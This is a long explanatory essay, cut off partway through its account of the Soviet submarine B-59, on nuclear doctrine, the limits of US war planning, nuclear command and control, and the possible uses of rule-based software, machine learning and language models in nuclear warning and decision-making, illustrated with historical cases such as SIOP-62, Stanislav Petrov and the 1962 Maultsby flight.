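# The limits of pre-planned nuclear doctrine and the role of AI in nuclear command and control

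## Doctrine, war plans and nuclear command systems

Nuclear doctrine is a state's principles on what its nuclear weapons are for and how it might use them. The United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Staff officers do much of the planning in peacetime, when they pick targets, match weapons to them and work out timings, because a leader facing an incoming attack may have only minutes to decide. No one can foresee a crisis in the same detail, so when one comes, a few people have to judge whether the plans fit it. They depend on sensors, computers and advisers for almost everything they know about the situation. Armed forces have used computers in this work since the 1950s, and governments are now considering artificial intelligence (AI) for more of it.

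### Doctrine, declaratory policy, war plan and order

Writers often use "doctrine" for four different things. Doctrine in the strict sense is the body of principles, part of it secret, that guides a state's own officials. Declaratory policy is the part the state announces to others. A war plan is the prepared set of targets, forces and timings from which a leader can order an attack. An attack order is the message assigning particular weapons to particular targets, and it exists only once a leader has decided to attack.

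A government's declared policy, its war plans and its leader's orders can differ. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the United States will not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps its obligations under it. Other governments can learn something from this declaratory policy about whom the United States would spare, but not which Russian targets a war plan covers or how many warheads it assigns to them. A plan for striking some country shows only that officers prepared one. A president may never choose it, or may ask for something that no plan contains. US law also uses separate terms for policy and plans. A reporting duty in the US Code (2021) covers changes to the country's nuclear employment "strategy, guidance, plans, or options", where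 "employment" means use.

### From presidential guidance to a launch order

The United States publishes a good deal about how one of these turns into the next, so its procedure is the easiest to follow.

US nuclear planning starts with secret guidance from the president, which sets out what planners must be able to achieve and within what limits. President Biden reportedly issued his version in April 2024 (Mount and Kristensen, 2024, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*). The public knows its outline because the law requires the Secretary of Defense to report on it to Congress. The Department of Defense's November 2024 report describes instructions to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, to keep every plan within the law of armed conflict, and to seek an end to any conflict at the lowest possible level of damage. Every plan for answering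 a limited attack must also include a concept for managing escalation, including by making a large-scale nuclear attack less likely.

The department then turns the president's guidance into more detailed military guidance, and planners update the war plans to match. When Congress received the report, about seven months after the reported date of the guidance, the department had not yet carried out either step. The plans available to a president may therefore still follow older instructions, possibly a predecessor's.

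Biden's guidance calls for both deliberate and adaptive planning. Planners write deliberate plans in advance, against specified nuclear-armed adversaries, and must leave enough room to tailor the response. Adaptive planning happens during the crisis, when staff build or adjust options as circumstances change. The requirement for adaptive planning reflects an expectation that the prepared plans will fall short somewhere and that staff officers will have to fill the gap quickly.

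What reaches the president at the end of all this is a set of options, meaning prepared attacks of different size and purpose. The Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to Congress, describes what would happen if the warning systems picked up an apparent attack:

1. An emergency conference links the president to the top military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and to the Secretary of Defense. These advisers give their assessment of the attack and explain the options.
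2. The president decides whether to respond and how. A military aide who is always close by carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared plans. If there is time, the president can ask for an alternative from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations.
3. The president proves his or her identity to officials at the Pentagon with codes that are reportedly on a card, the "biscuit".
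4. The launch order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM readies the weapons that the chosen option requires.

Long-range missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack, holding the conference and transmitting the order would use up part of this time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and choose. This estimate applies to launch under attack, which means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands, and not to every nuclear crisis. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it, and the most plausible scenarios would allow time for full deliberation.

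### The command system

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate US systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office projection of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034. In its 2022 review the Department of Defense lists five essential functions:

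- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it, which means working out what kind of attack it is;
- adaptive nuclear planning;
- conferencing for decisions, so that the president and advisers can confer wherever they are;
- receiving and executing the president's orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces.

An older list of functions, from the Pentagon's 2020 handbook, is still in circulation. It has "situation monitoring" where the 2022 review has detection and warning, and it separates managing the forces (training, deployment, maintenance) from directing them. The difference matters little in practice. Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the functions would blur together in a crisis, when people are short of time and trying to reconcile conflicting inputs.

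The physical chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and radars that track the missile later in its flight. The official assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, so that a fault in one should not be mistaken for an attack. Command posts at the Pentagon and in Omaha monitor the forces, and specially equipped aircraft can take over if those posts are lost. Phone lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites connect this system to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

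The United States and Canada completed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By that same year the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental missile, which those radars could not detect. New radars for missiles followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s, each in a separate programme. Nobody designed the system as a whole, and Cortino and Murphy report that many people call it a patchwork. The radar line is a small example of a problem that recurs with war plans, because its builders prepared carefully for an attack by bombers and the threat changed as they finished.

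### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use, and that no one can ever use them without such an order or set one off by accident. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. Measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other. If any crew could fire a weapon immediately, it would be very reliable but also very dangerous. Requiring a dozen confirmations from the capital would protect against a rogue officer, but would make the weapon useless once an enemy had destroyed the capital.

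The best-known device on the "never" side is the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon itself. No one can arm the weapon without the right code, which the crew does not have until higher authority releases it. Hays thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 prompted or accelerated the spread of these locks. "Accelerated" seems more accurate, since the presidential memorandum he cites on locks for weapons in NATO dates from June of that year.

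Two-person rules are a procedural safeguard that also protects against unauthorised use. US practice requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In the underground centres that control US land-based missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. A second crew at another site must normally do the same before the missiles fire.

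Pre-delegation serves "always" by letting a leader authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, as President Eisenhower did for some US commanders in the 1950s. The reasoning is that an enemy might otherwise hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the links to the forces. That hope is much weaker if a commander elsewhere already holds the authority. The drawback is that more people can start a nuclear war, and each must judge, perhaps with poor information and no one to ask, whether the stated conditions have been met.

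Locks and two-person rules guard against theft, accident and disobedience, but not against a president who sends a properly authenticated order because of a false warning. Such an order would satisfy both demands as officials usually state them, that the weapons fire when ordered and that no one fires them without authority. Preventing that mistake depends on the quality of the warning and the judgement of the people who interpret it. Most proposals for AI would affect the warning or its interpretation.

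### Who can order nuclear use

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications, but the president would not need his agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

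Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, also leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Accounts of the Russian system commonly describe three communication briefcases, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Public sources do not make clear whether the other two must agree, or what they could do if the president were dead.

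In the United Kingdom, the authority belongs to the prime minister. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. In France, the authority belongs to the president. China's arrangements are the least clear of the five. Authority appears to belong to the top leadership of the Communist Party and its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, but the government has not disclosed whether he could give the order alone or who would act if nobody could reach him.

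### Rules, machine learning and language models

Claims about AI in nuclear command are hard to assess without knowing what kind of software they refer to.

Fixed-rule automation follows conditions that programmers wrote down. A simplified warning program might alert an operator if a heat source is brighter than a set threshold and moves like a rising missile. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can inspect the rule that produced it. With machine learning, developers instead supply many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal values until it can recognise, say, missile launchers in satellite photographs. No one writes the rule, so the software can behave in ways its designers did not expect, particularly when real conditions differ from the examples. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained on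 huge quantities of text to produce written replies. They can summarise reports or recommend a course of action, but they can also produce false statements in equally fluent prose.

There is good evidence that nuclear warning systems use rule-based software. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that missile-warning systems use it to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, also describes rule-based programs that combine data from several command centres for early warning.

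The public record on machine learning is thinner. The clearest case is Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into a single picture. But their source is a 2021 news article about NORAD, and it does not establish that machine learning is used in the formal assessment of a nuclear attack. Their primer also describes machine learning that predicts equipment failures, tracks mobile launchers and reads diplomatic messages for signs of tension. It does not consistently separate what such systems do from what they could do, so it is more useful as a list of plausible uses than as an inventory of current ones. The Federation of American Scientists says only that the United States is likely exploring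 machine learning for its nuclear forces.

Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions of "AI". The federation's workshop findings count rule-based programs as "classic AI", while a background paper in the same publication says that AI in the context of NC3 generally means machine learning. It is safe to say that the United States already uses AI in nuclear warning if the term includes rule-based programs, but if it means machine learning, the claim needs much more evidence than anyone has published.

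Language models have been publicly proposed for NC3, but the Federation of American Scientists finds it unclear from public reporting whether any nuclear command system includes them. The uses under discussion range from writing training scenarios and helping with war games to recommending military action to a commander. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". He did not say whether that includes language models, and he described adopting AI and machine learning into the nuclear architecture as a gap still to be bridged. Participants in the federation's workshop thought that much of the US system was too old to support modern AI in operations at all, and they saw a chance to decide where such software belongs before engineers settle the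 design of the replacements.

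## Why war plans cannot anticipate a nuclear crisis

Any software for adaptive planning would have to deal with whatever the prepared plans had missed, so it helps to know why plans miss things. Critics of nuclear war planning give four main reasons:

- A crisis can take more forms than planners can list.
- The opponent adapts to what it expects the plan to be.
- Information reaches leaders late, and some of it is wrong.
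- Each side's precautions can alarm the other, which then takes precautions of its own.

All four arguments are true to some degree, but they do not count equally against planning. The argument about numbers is probably the weakest, although it sounds the most damning. It seems stronger in light of how planners have sorted situations in practice.

### Too many situations to list

Suppose a president needs the answers to only ten yes-or-no questions before choosing a response, such as whether a nuclear weapon has exploded anywhere, whether the satellites and radars agree, whether Russia is the attacker, whether China has joined in, and whether the other side's leader still answers the phone. Ten answers can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. The US war plan that President Nixon inherited in 1969 had five major options, so each would have had to cover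 an average of about 205 of the 1,024 situations.

Planners can reasonably reply that they only need to group situations, not list each one. A fire drill works without anyone knowing which room will burn, because nearly every fire calls for the same response. In the example, a one-sentence rule that forbids retaliation unless a nuclear weapon has exploded splits the 1,024 situations into two groups of 512. Some of the combinations could also never occur.

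The number of possible situations therefore proves little. Grouping them works when the situations in a group call for the same response, and it fails when planners have left out a fact that would change the choice. A nuclear crisis involves many such facts, including whether an attack was deliberate and what the attacker wants. Fire services can also check their drills against thousands of fires, but nobody can check a war plan's groupings this way because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

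### SIOP-62

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), the first US plan to put the country's long-range nuclear forces on one timetable, is an example of poor grouping. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on it on 13 September 1961, and the political scientist Scott Sagan published the declassified text in *International Security* in 1987. According to this briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), planners narrowed more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. They covered these with 1,060 aiming points, since one weapon could often destroy several installations.

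The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had had to prepare. With no preparation, 1,004 bombers and missiles could launch at once, carrying 1,685 weapons. After six hours, 1,658 were ready to launch, and after 14 hours or more, 2,244 were ready, carrying 3,267 weapons. A war that began over Berlin and a war that began by mistake would therefore lead to the same option if the forces had had the same time to prepare.

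A president could adjust the plan a little. He could order it as retaliation or as a pre-emptive strike, and he could spare the Soviet satellite states, except for their defences. In principle he could also forbid direct attacks on cities. But the Chiefs warned Kennedy that any partial attack carried "grave risks", because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

The objections to holding back part of the attack were mostly practical. The first weapons would destroy air defences at the edge of Soviet territory, and later crews would fly through the gap and bomb deeper defences as they went. If a president cancelled the early strikes, the later crews would meet defences the planners had counted on destroying. Staff officers had no effective way to rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out, and most of the weapons a president held back might not survive to be used later.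 Soviet leaders might not even notice the restraint, because about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, many of them close to cities, and fallout would kill many millions of people in any case.

The Chiefs also argued that extra options would themselves be dangerous. After an all-out surprise attack, communications would be broken and commanders missing, and a long list of options would confuse the surviving officers. This argument deserves more respect than it usually gets, because each option added for a president who has time to think also increases the chance of a mistake when there is no time.

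Part of the rigidity came from the equipment of the time. Lemnitzer accepted that this could change in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, written three months before the briefing, but he opposed limits on targets until US forces were safe enough from attack to keep some in reserve. Submarines and missiles in hardened silos later provided much of that safety. In 1961, though, the plan gave Kennedy very few options between doing nothing and mass killing. Official estimates, cited in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), put the expected deaths at 108 million in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

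The plan's writers also had not planned for the Berlin crisis. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved SIOP-62 in December 1960, and East Germany closed the border in Berlin in August 1961. US officials then had to consider how a fight over access to the city might turn nuclear. One of them, Carl Kaysen, was a Harvard economist who had been a White House assistant for about a month, according to the Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961). Kaysen pointed out that SIOP-62 predated the crisis and might not fit it, and he outlined a much smaller attack as an alternative. A few civilians could sketch a different plan within weeks, but nobody could have done so in the minutes after a warning.

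### An opponent who adapts

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that SIOP-62 gave a very high assurance of success against the Soviet targets that posed a direct nuclear threat to the United States. Ten years later a National Security Council committee judged that US forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability", according to declassified records collected in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005). Over that decade the Soviet Union had built many more missiles and put them in silos and submarines, where they would be hard to destroy in an American first strike.

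In *Nuclear Policy*, a January 1974 memorandum to Nixon, national security adviser Kissinger wrote that the military had designed its options when the United States had massive nuclear superiority. The two sides were now roughly equal, but the only planned response to aggression was still a major attack on the Soviet Union, which could destroy the United States in return.

This is good evidence that opponents adapt, but it doesn't show that planners can't keep up. The planners had ten years to respond and mostly didn't, which looks more like a bureaucratic failure than a limit on planning. Adaptation during a crisis is harder to handle. An opponent that expects a strike on its bomber bases can disperse the bombers in hours, and one that learns which places a plan doesn't target can move its headquarters there.

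Planners also want their opponents to adapt in one respect, since deterrence works only if the other side changes its behaviour because of what it expects. So this second reason supports keeping the details of plans secret and revising them often, but not giving up on plans.

### Information that is late or wrong

In the same June 1961 memorandum, Lemnitzer complained of the "paucity of our intelligence" on some key military targets in the Soviet bloc and China. He was right to worry. That month, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. On 21 September, eight days after Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-62, they cut the estimate to 10 to 25.

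During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US officers had a plan ready for invading Cuba. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which the troops might have used against a landing force. Most of the Americans who had managed the crisis learned this about 30 years later.

Planners can allow for some kinds of uncertainty. Those who prepared SIOP-62 knew that many bombers would never arrive, so they assigned several weapons from different bases to the same target until the chance of delivering one reached the required level, which was at least 75 per cent. But this method covers only doubts that planners already have, so it doesn't help if the target list is wrong or the president has misread what the opponent intends. It also makes attacks larger, because planners usually respond to doubt about a target by assigning more weapons to it.

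Bad information also hurts improvised responses. Kennedy's advisers spent days in October 1962 working out their own responses, but they knew no more about the short-range warheads than the officers who had written the invasion plan. The advantage of judgement is that a person can wait and look again, which sometimes brings better information. This matters most in a false alarm, when the right response is to do nothing.

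### Adding more and smaller options

If a few huge options fit badly, planners can write more options and make some of them much smaller. With 50 options instead of five, each would have to cover about 20 of the 1,024 situations in the earlier example.

President Nixon received his first briefing on the nuclear war plan on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. Burr reports that the options startled both Nixon and Kissinger. The plan had five major attack options, three pre-emptive and two retaliatory, which differed mainly in whether they targeted conventional forces and cities. In 1971 even the smallest option needed about 3,200 weapons. After later revisions, the smallest still used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's 1973 *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. A president could also spare particular countries, or the command centres in Moscow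 and Beijing.

National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which Nixon signed on 17 January 1974, called for options with limits that the United States could "clearly and credibly" communicate to the enemy (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, 2022). That April, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger turned the directive into instructions for planners. These instructions, issued as the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), concede the critics' main point, that "the full range of politico-military conditions cannot be anticipated". They therefore ask planners to give up some military effectiveness so that a president can leave targets out or adapt an option. Where planners could prepare only a general plan, they were to set up and practise a procedure for writing a specific one quickly.

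The small options were meant to control escalation. The United States would strike a few targets within boundaries that the enemy could recognise, and hold back from others that the enemy valued to give it a reason to stop. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* quotes NSDM-242's aim of giving the enemy "opportunities to reconsider his actions". US forces would also spare the enemy's top leaders and their sensors, because someone had to see that the attack was limited and be able to order a halt.

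Each of these steps depends on how the enemy interprets the attack, and US officials were unsure about that from the start. In 1973 General John Meyer, who commanded the US bomber and missile force, doubted that Soviet leaders would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. William Colby, the director of the CIA, warned that they might escalate through a misunderstanding. Kissinger believed that they would look for excuses not to escalate. A CIA study in August 1974 was less hopeful. According to Burr's summary, the study concluded that the Soviet Union would probably prepare for some limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China, but was less likely to adopt the idea for strikes between continents.

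According to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Too Mild a Nuclear Option”?*, Kissinger complained in 1974 that many of the small nuclear options he saw were too timid. He thought a very mild strike might persuade the enemy to carry on or to reply in kind. Planners therefore have to make the attack small enough for the enemy to see that it is limited, but large enough to make the enemy stop. Where that narrow range lies, if it exists, depends on how a few people in another capital think.

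The new options were also slow to arrive. A senior officer on the Joint Staff told Kissinger in 1973 that the work could take up to two years. The revised war plan took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing and well after his resignation.

### Whether anyone could control a limited nuclear war

The best-known critique of limited nuclear war, *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball, concentrates on equipment. To fight such a war, leaders on both sides need working sensors, command posts and communications for days or weeks, and these were much more fragile than the missiles. Ball estimated that 50 to 100 warheads could probably destroy the fixed command posts of the US leadership or badly damage its links to the forces. Even if both sides tried to spare each other's command systems, he thought control would become very hard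 to keep after several tens of explosions, partly because a nuclear burst can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area.

Pentagon analysts had reached a similar conclusion before NSDM-242. Burr recounts that a 1969 study for Kissinger found the United States could carry out a prepared attack well enough, but its command centres could not survive and function as a limited nuclear war would require. The problem remained under President Carter. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, one of his officials described limited nuclear war as "a doctrine but with only part of the capability to implement it".

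Ball's numbers describe the equipment of around 1980 and don't apply directly to today's, but his general point is less dated. A single massive retaliation requires the command system to work once, whereas a limited war requires it to keep working while nuclear weapons go off. Adding options therefore helps a plan cover more situations, but also makes it depend more on information and communications that are likely to be failing during such a war.

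People often cite Proud Prophet, a war game the Pentagon held in June 1983, as proof that limited nuclear war escalates out of control. The heavily redacted report that the Pentagon released in 2012 is good evidence that the game took place, but the account of the escalation comes mainly from *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part. In his account, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, played in secret. The players tried strategies that US officials were then proposing, including limited nuclear strikes. The Soviet side answered with more force each time, until the game ended in an all-out exchange with half a billion dead.

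Bracken was there, so his recollection is some evidence, but later writers have treated it as more authoritative than it is. One website about the game, *Proud Prophet*, presents the figure of half a billion dead as a quotation from the Pentagon's report, although the released text does not contain it. The figure may be in the redacted passages, but nobody outside the government can check.

Even if Bracken remembered everything correctly, Proud Prophet was one game with one set of players, who knew that no one would die. It would show that experienced officials with limited options can fail to keep a nuclear war limited, but not how often they would fail. The claim that the game turned the US government against limited nuclear war is harder to accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that every later administration has kept the basic approach of NSDM-242, and President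 Biden's 2024 guidance on managing escalation fits that reading.

### Precautions that alarm the other side

So far the trouble has been that leaders know too little about their opponent. They can also change the opponent's behaviour without meaning to.

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen examines how a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet Union could escalate through deliberate acts that had unintended effects on the opponent. NATO pilots, for example, would want to destroy Soviet radars and anti-aircraft missiles so that they could fly safely, but some of those radars would also help protect Soviet nuclear forces. Moscow could interpret the loss of the radars as preparation for a strike on those forces, and Soviet commanders might disperse their missiles or prepare them for launch. NATO would then see Soviet nuclear forces going on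 alert and raise its own readiness. Posen saw a similar danger in hunting Soviet submarines in northern waters, because attack submarines and submarines carrying nuclear missiles used the same seas.

Nobody in this sequence makes a mistake or disobeys an order, which makes it hard to plan for. Officers planning an air campaign are thinking about getting aircraft home, and they may not know which radars matter to the other side's nuclear commanders. The war Posen describes never happened, so his argument rests on how the forces and plans of the time would have interacted rather than on a record of leaders who escalated.

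In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan studied organisational accidents using a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed from industrial disasters such as Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal", or eventually inevitable, in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time or slack to step in. Other researchers believed that training, backups and a strong safety culture could make even such systems reliable. Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear operations and found far more close calls than the optimists would have predicted.

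Plans can make both properties worse. When commanders raise the alert level, units everywhere carry out steps that someone wrote years before, and no one looks at all of them together. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, the US Air Force fired a long-range missile from California over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Sagan found that crews at the same base had by then put nuclear warheads on other missiles. An observer who knew about the warheads and saw the launch would have had good reason to be frightened.

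A stranger case followed the next day. Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests near the North Pole. He was navigating by the stars, and the northern lights kept him from seeing them properly. He went off course and flew over the Chukotka Peninsula in eastern Siberia. (Another U-2 pilot, Rudolf Anderson, died the same day when a Soviet missile crew shot him down over Cuba, and US destroyers were using signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface.)

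Soviet fighters took off to intercept Maultsby, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the alert, ground crews had replaced the F-102s' ordinary air-to-air missiles with nuclear ones, and Sagan found that little besides the pilots' discipline would have stopped them from firing. The two groups never met. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided back and landed safely in Alaska. In a letter to Kennedy the next day, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pointed out how easily the Soviets could have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

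Each American step made sense to the people who took it. Someone had planned the sampling flight as routine intelligence work, someone else had decided that interceptors should carry nuclear missiles during an alert, and a controller sent fighters to help a lost pilot. It seems no one had considered what would happen if all three coincided near the Soviet border. This fits Sagan's theory very well but Posen's only in part, because Maultsby crossed the border by accident. Both sides then sent fighters on purpose, however, and each could have seen the other's as a threat.

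The incident does not show how close the world came to war. Nobody fired, and Khrushchev responded to the flight with a complaint. A defender of the command system could say that its people coped with a bad surprise, and Sagan could answer that they were lucky. Both accounts fit the absence of a nuclear war, and arguments from close calls generally have this weakness. Still, this seems the strongest of the four reasons to expect plans to fall short. Better intelligence and more options would help with the other three, but here the plans themselves create part of the danger.

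### What planning is good for

The best defence of war planning is that it can be useful even if the plans predict nothing. President Eisenhower, whose administration produced SIOP-62, said in a 1957 speech that plans are worthless but planning is everything, since an emergency by definition won't happen the way anyone planned.

One benefit of planning is that it exposes conflicts between a country's own forces that improvising commanders would discover only during an attack. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an analysis in March 1960 found that the bomber command planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and other commanders the rest, and that more than one commander often had an interest in the same target. Worldwide conferences and coordination centres in England and Hawaii had not solved the problem. Once a joint staff put every attack on a single timetable, it could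 remove the duplicates and make sure that one crew's bomb did not destroy another crew's aircraft.

Planning also gives people practice, including leaders. In May 1969 Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post, probably running through the war plan's options. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon asked many questions about the number of deaths. The plan was a bad one, but Nixon learned this from the briefing and the exercise before he needed to use it. In 1974 the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave a related reason for preparing options, saying that officials can estimate the consequences of an attack much better if someone has already worked out what it would involve.

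Credibility is the most contested benefit of planning. An enemy has little reason to fear an attack that no one has prepared and no crew has practised. Kissinger worried in 1972 that a president whose only nuclear option was an all-out attack might be paralysed in a crisis, and that an enemy might count on it. When Carter's national security adviser asked in 1977 whether to keep or cancel NSDM-242, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) defended limited options as an aid to deterrence. The strategist Thomas Schelling had argued that a threat can also work by raising a risk that neither side fully controls, so a threat can be credible without a detailed plan. In 1973, State Department staff accepted the value of flexibility but feared that a set of neat, small options would make leaders overconfident about using them.

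That danger is greater if leaders don't know what is in the plans, and military staffs have not always told them. In March 1970 Kissinger flew to the bomber command's headquarters in Nebraska to learn more about the options. The commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported afterwards that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had deliberately avoided certain aspects of the plan.

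## The judgement of individual commanders

When a plan does not fit the situation, the person present has to decide what to do, and may be quite junior. In September 1983 that person was a lieutenant colonel at a warning console, and in October 1962 the captain of a submarine that could not contact Moscow. Many people believe that officers like these prevented a nuclear war by thinking for themselves. The evidence partly supports that belief but is less clear than popular accounts suggest, and the same freedom has let officers make crises more dangerous.

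Judgement here means deciding what to do in a situation the rules did not foresee. It differs from disobedience, which is breaking a rule that does cover the situation, and from delegated authority, which is a decision a superior has handed over in advance. Judgement and disobedience can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an officer has a standing order to report every missile launch that satellites detect, and he thinks one detection is a fault. If he ignores the order because he disagrees with it, he is disobeying, but if he reports a suspected fault, he is interpreting an order whose author probably never considered faults.

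### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and his screen showed a US missile launch and then four more. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that the system gave the alert its highest confidence level. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Relations with the United States were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

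Petrov decided the alarm was false. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov the man who saved the world dies at 77* (2017), he had trained to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed far too few, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground-based radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Radars cannot see missiles that are still below the horizon, so Petrov should have expected a blank radar screen for the first few minutes of even a real attack. The small number of missiles was better evidence, but it depended on an assumption about American plans. The US war plan had included small attacks since 1976, so a launch of five missiles was less absurd than his training suggested. It would still have been a very strange way to start a war, with no fighting under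 way and no demand for the Soviet Union to meet.

Accounts disagree about what Petrov did next. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, in breach of his instructions. Nazir and Imtiaz write that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. The phone call seems more likely, because Petrov told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he had informed his superiors of a false alarm. Much of the disagreement may come from loose wording, since an officer who reports a malfunction has also not reported an attack.

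The difference affects what the case can prove. If Petrov stayed silent, he kept a warning from the people whose job was to weigh it, and if he was wrong, they would have lost most of their time to do so. If he phoned, he gave them an expert opinion that they could question, which is much closer to ordinary judgement than to disobedience. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that he was officially reprimanded for not following protocol, although Petrov told Hoffman that the investigators had complained that he had not kept the log.

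It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Nazir and Imtiaz think a Soviet strike would have been "almost certain" if he had reported an attack. But he could not launch anything himself, and several more people would have had to believe the warning. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that Soviet leaders would never have considered a nuclear strike based on data from a single system. Russian officials have an interest in making Soviet command and control look safe, but their claim is at least plausible, because radar data could have contradicted the satellite warning before any missile landed.

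### The nuclear torpedo on B-59

There is more evidence about the Soviet submarine B-59 than about Petrov, but it is harder to reconcile. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October, American aircraft and destroyers found B-59 and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Its batteries were nearly flat and carbon dioxide was building up. The temperature inside was at least 45°C, and officers were fainting at their posts.

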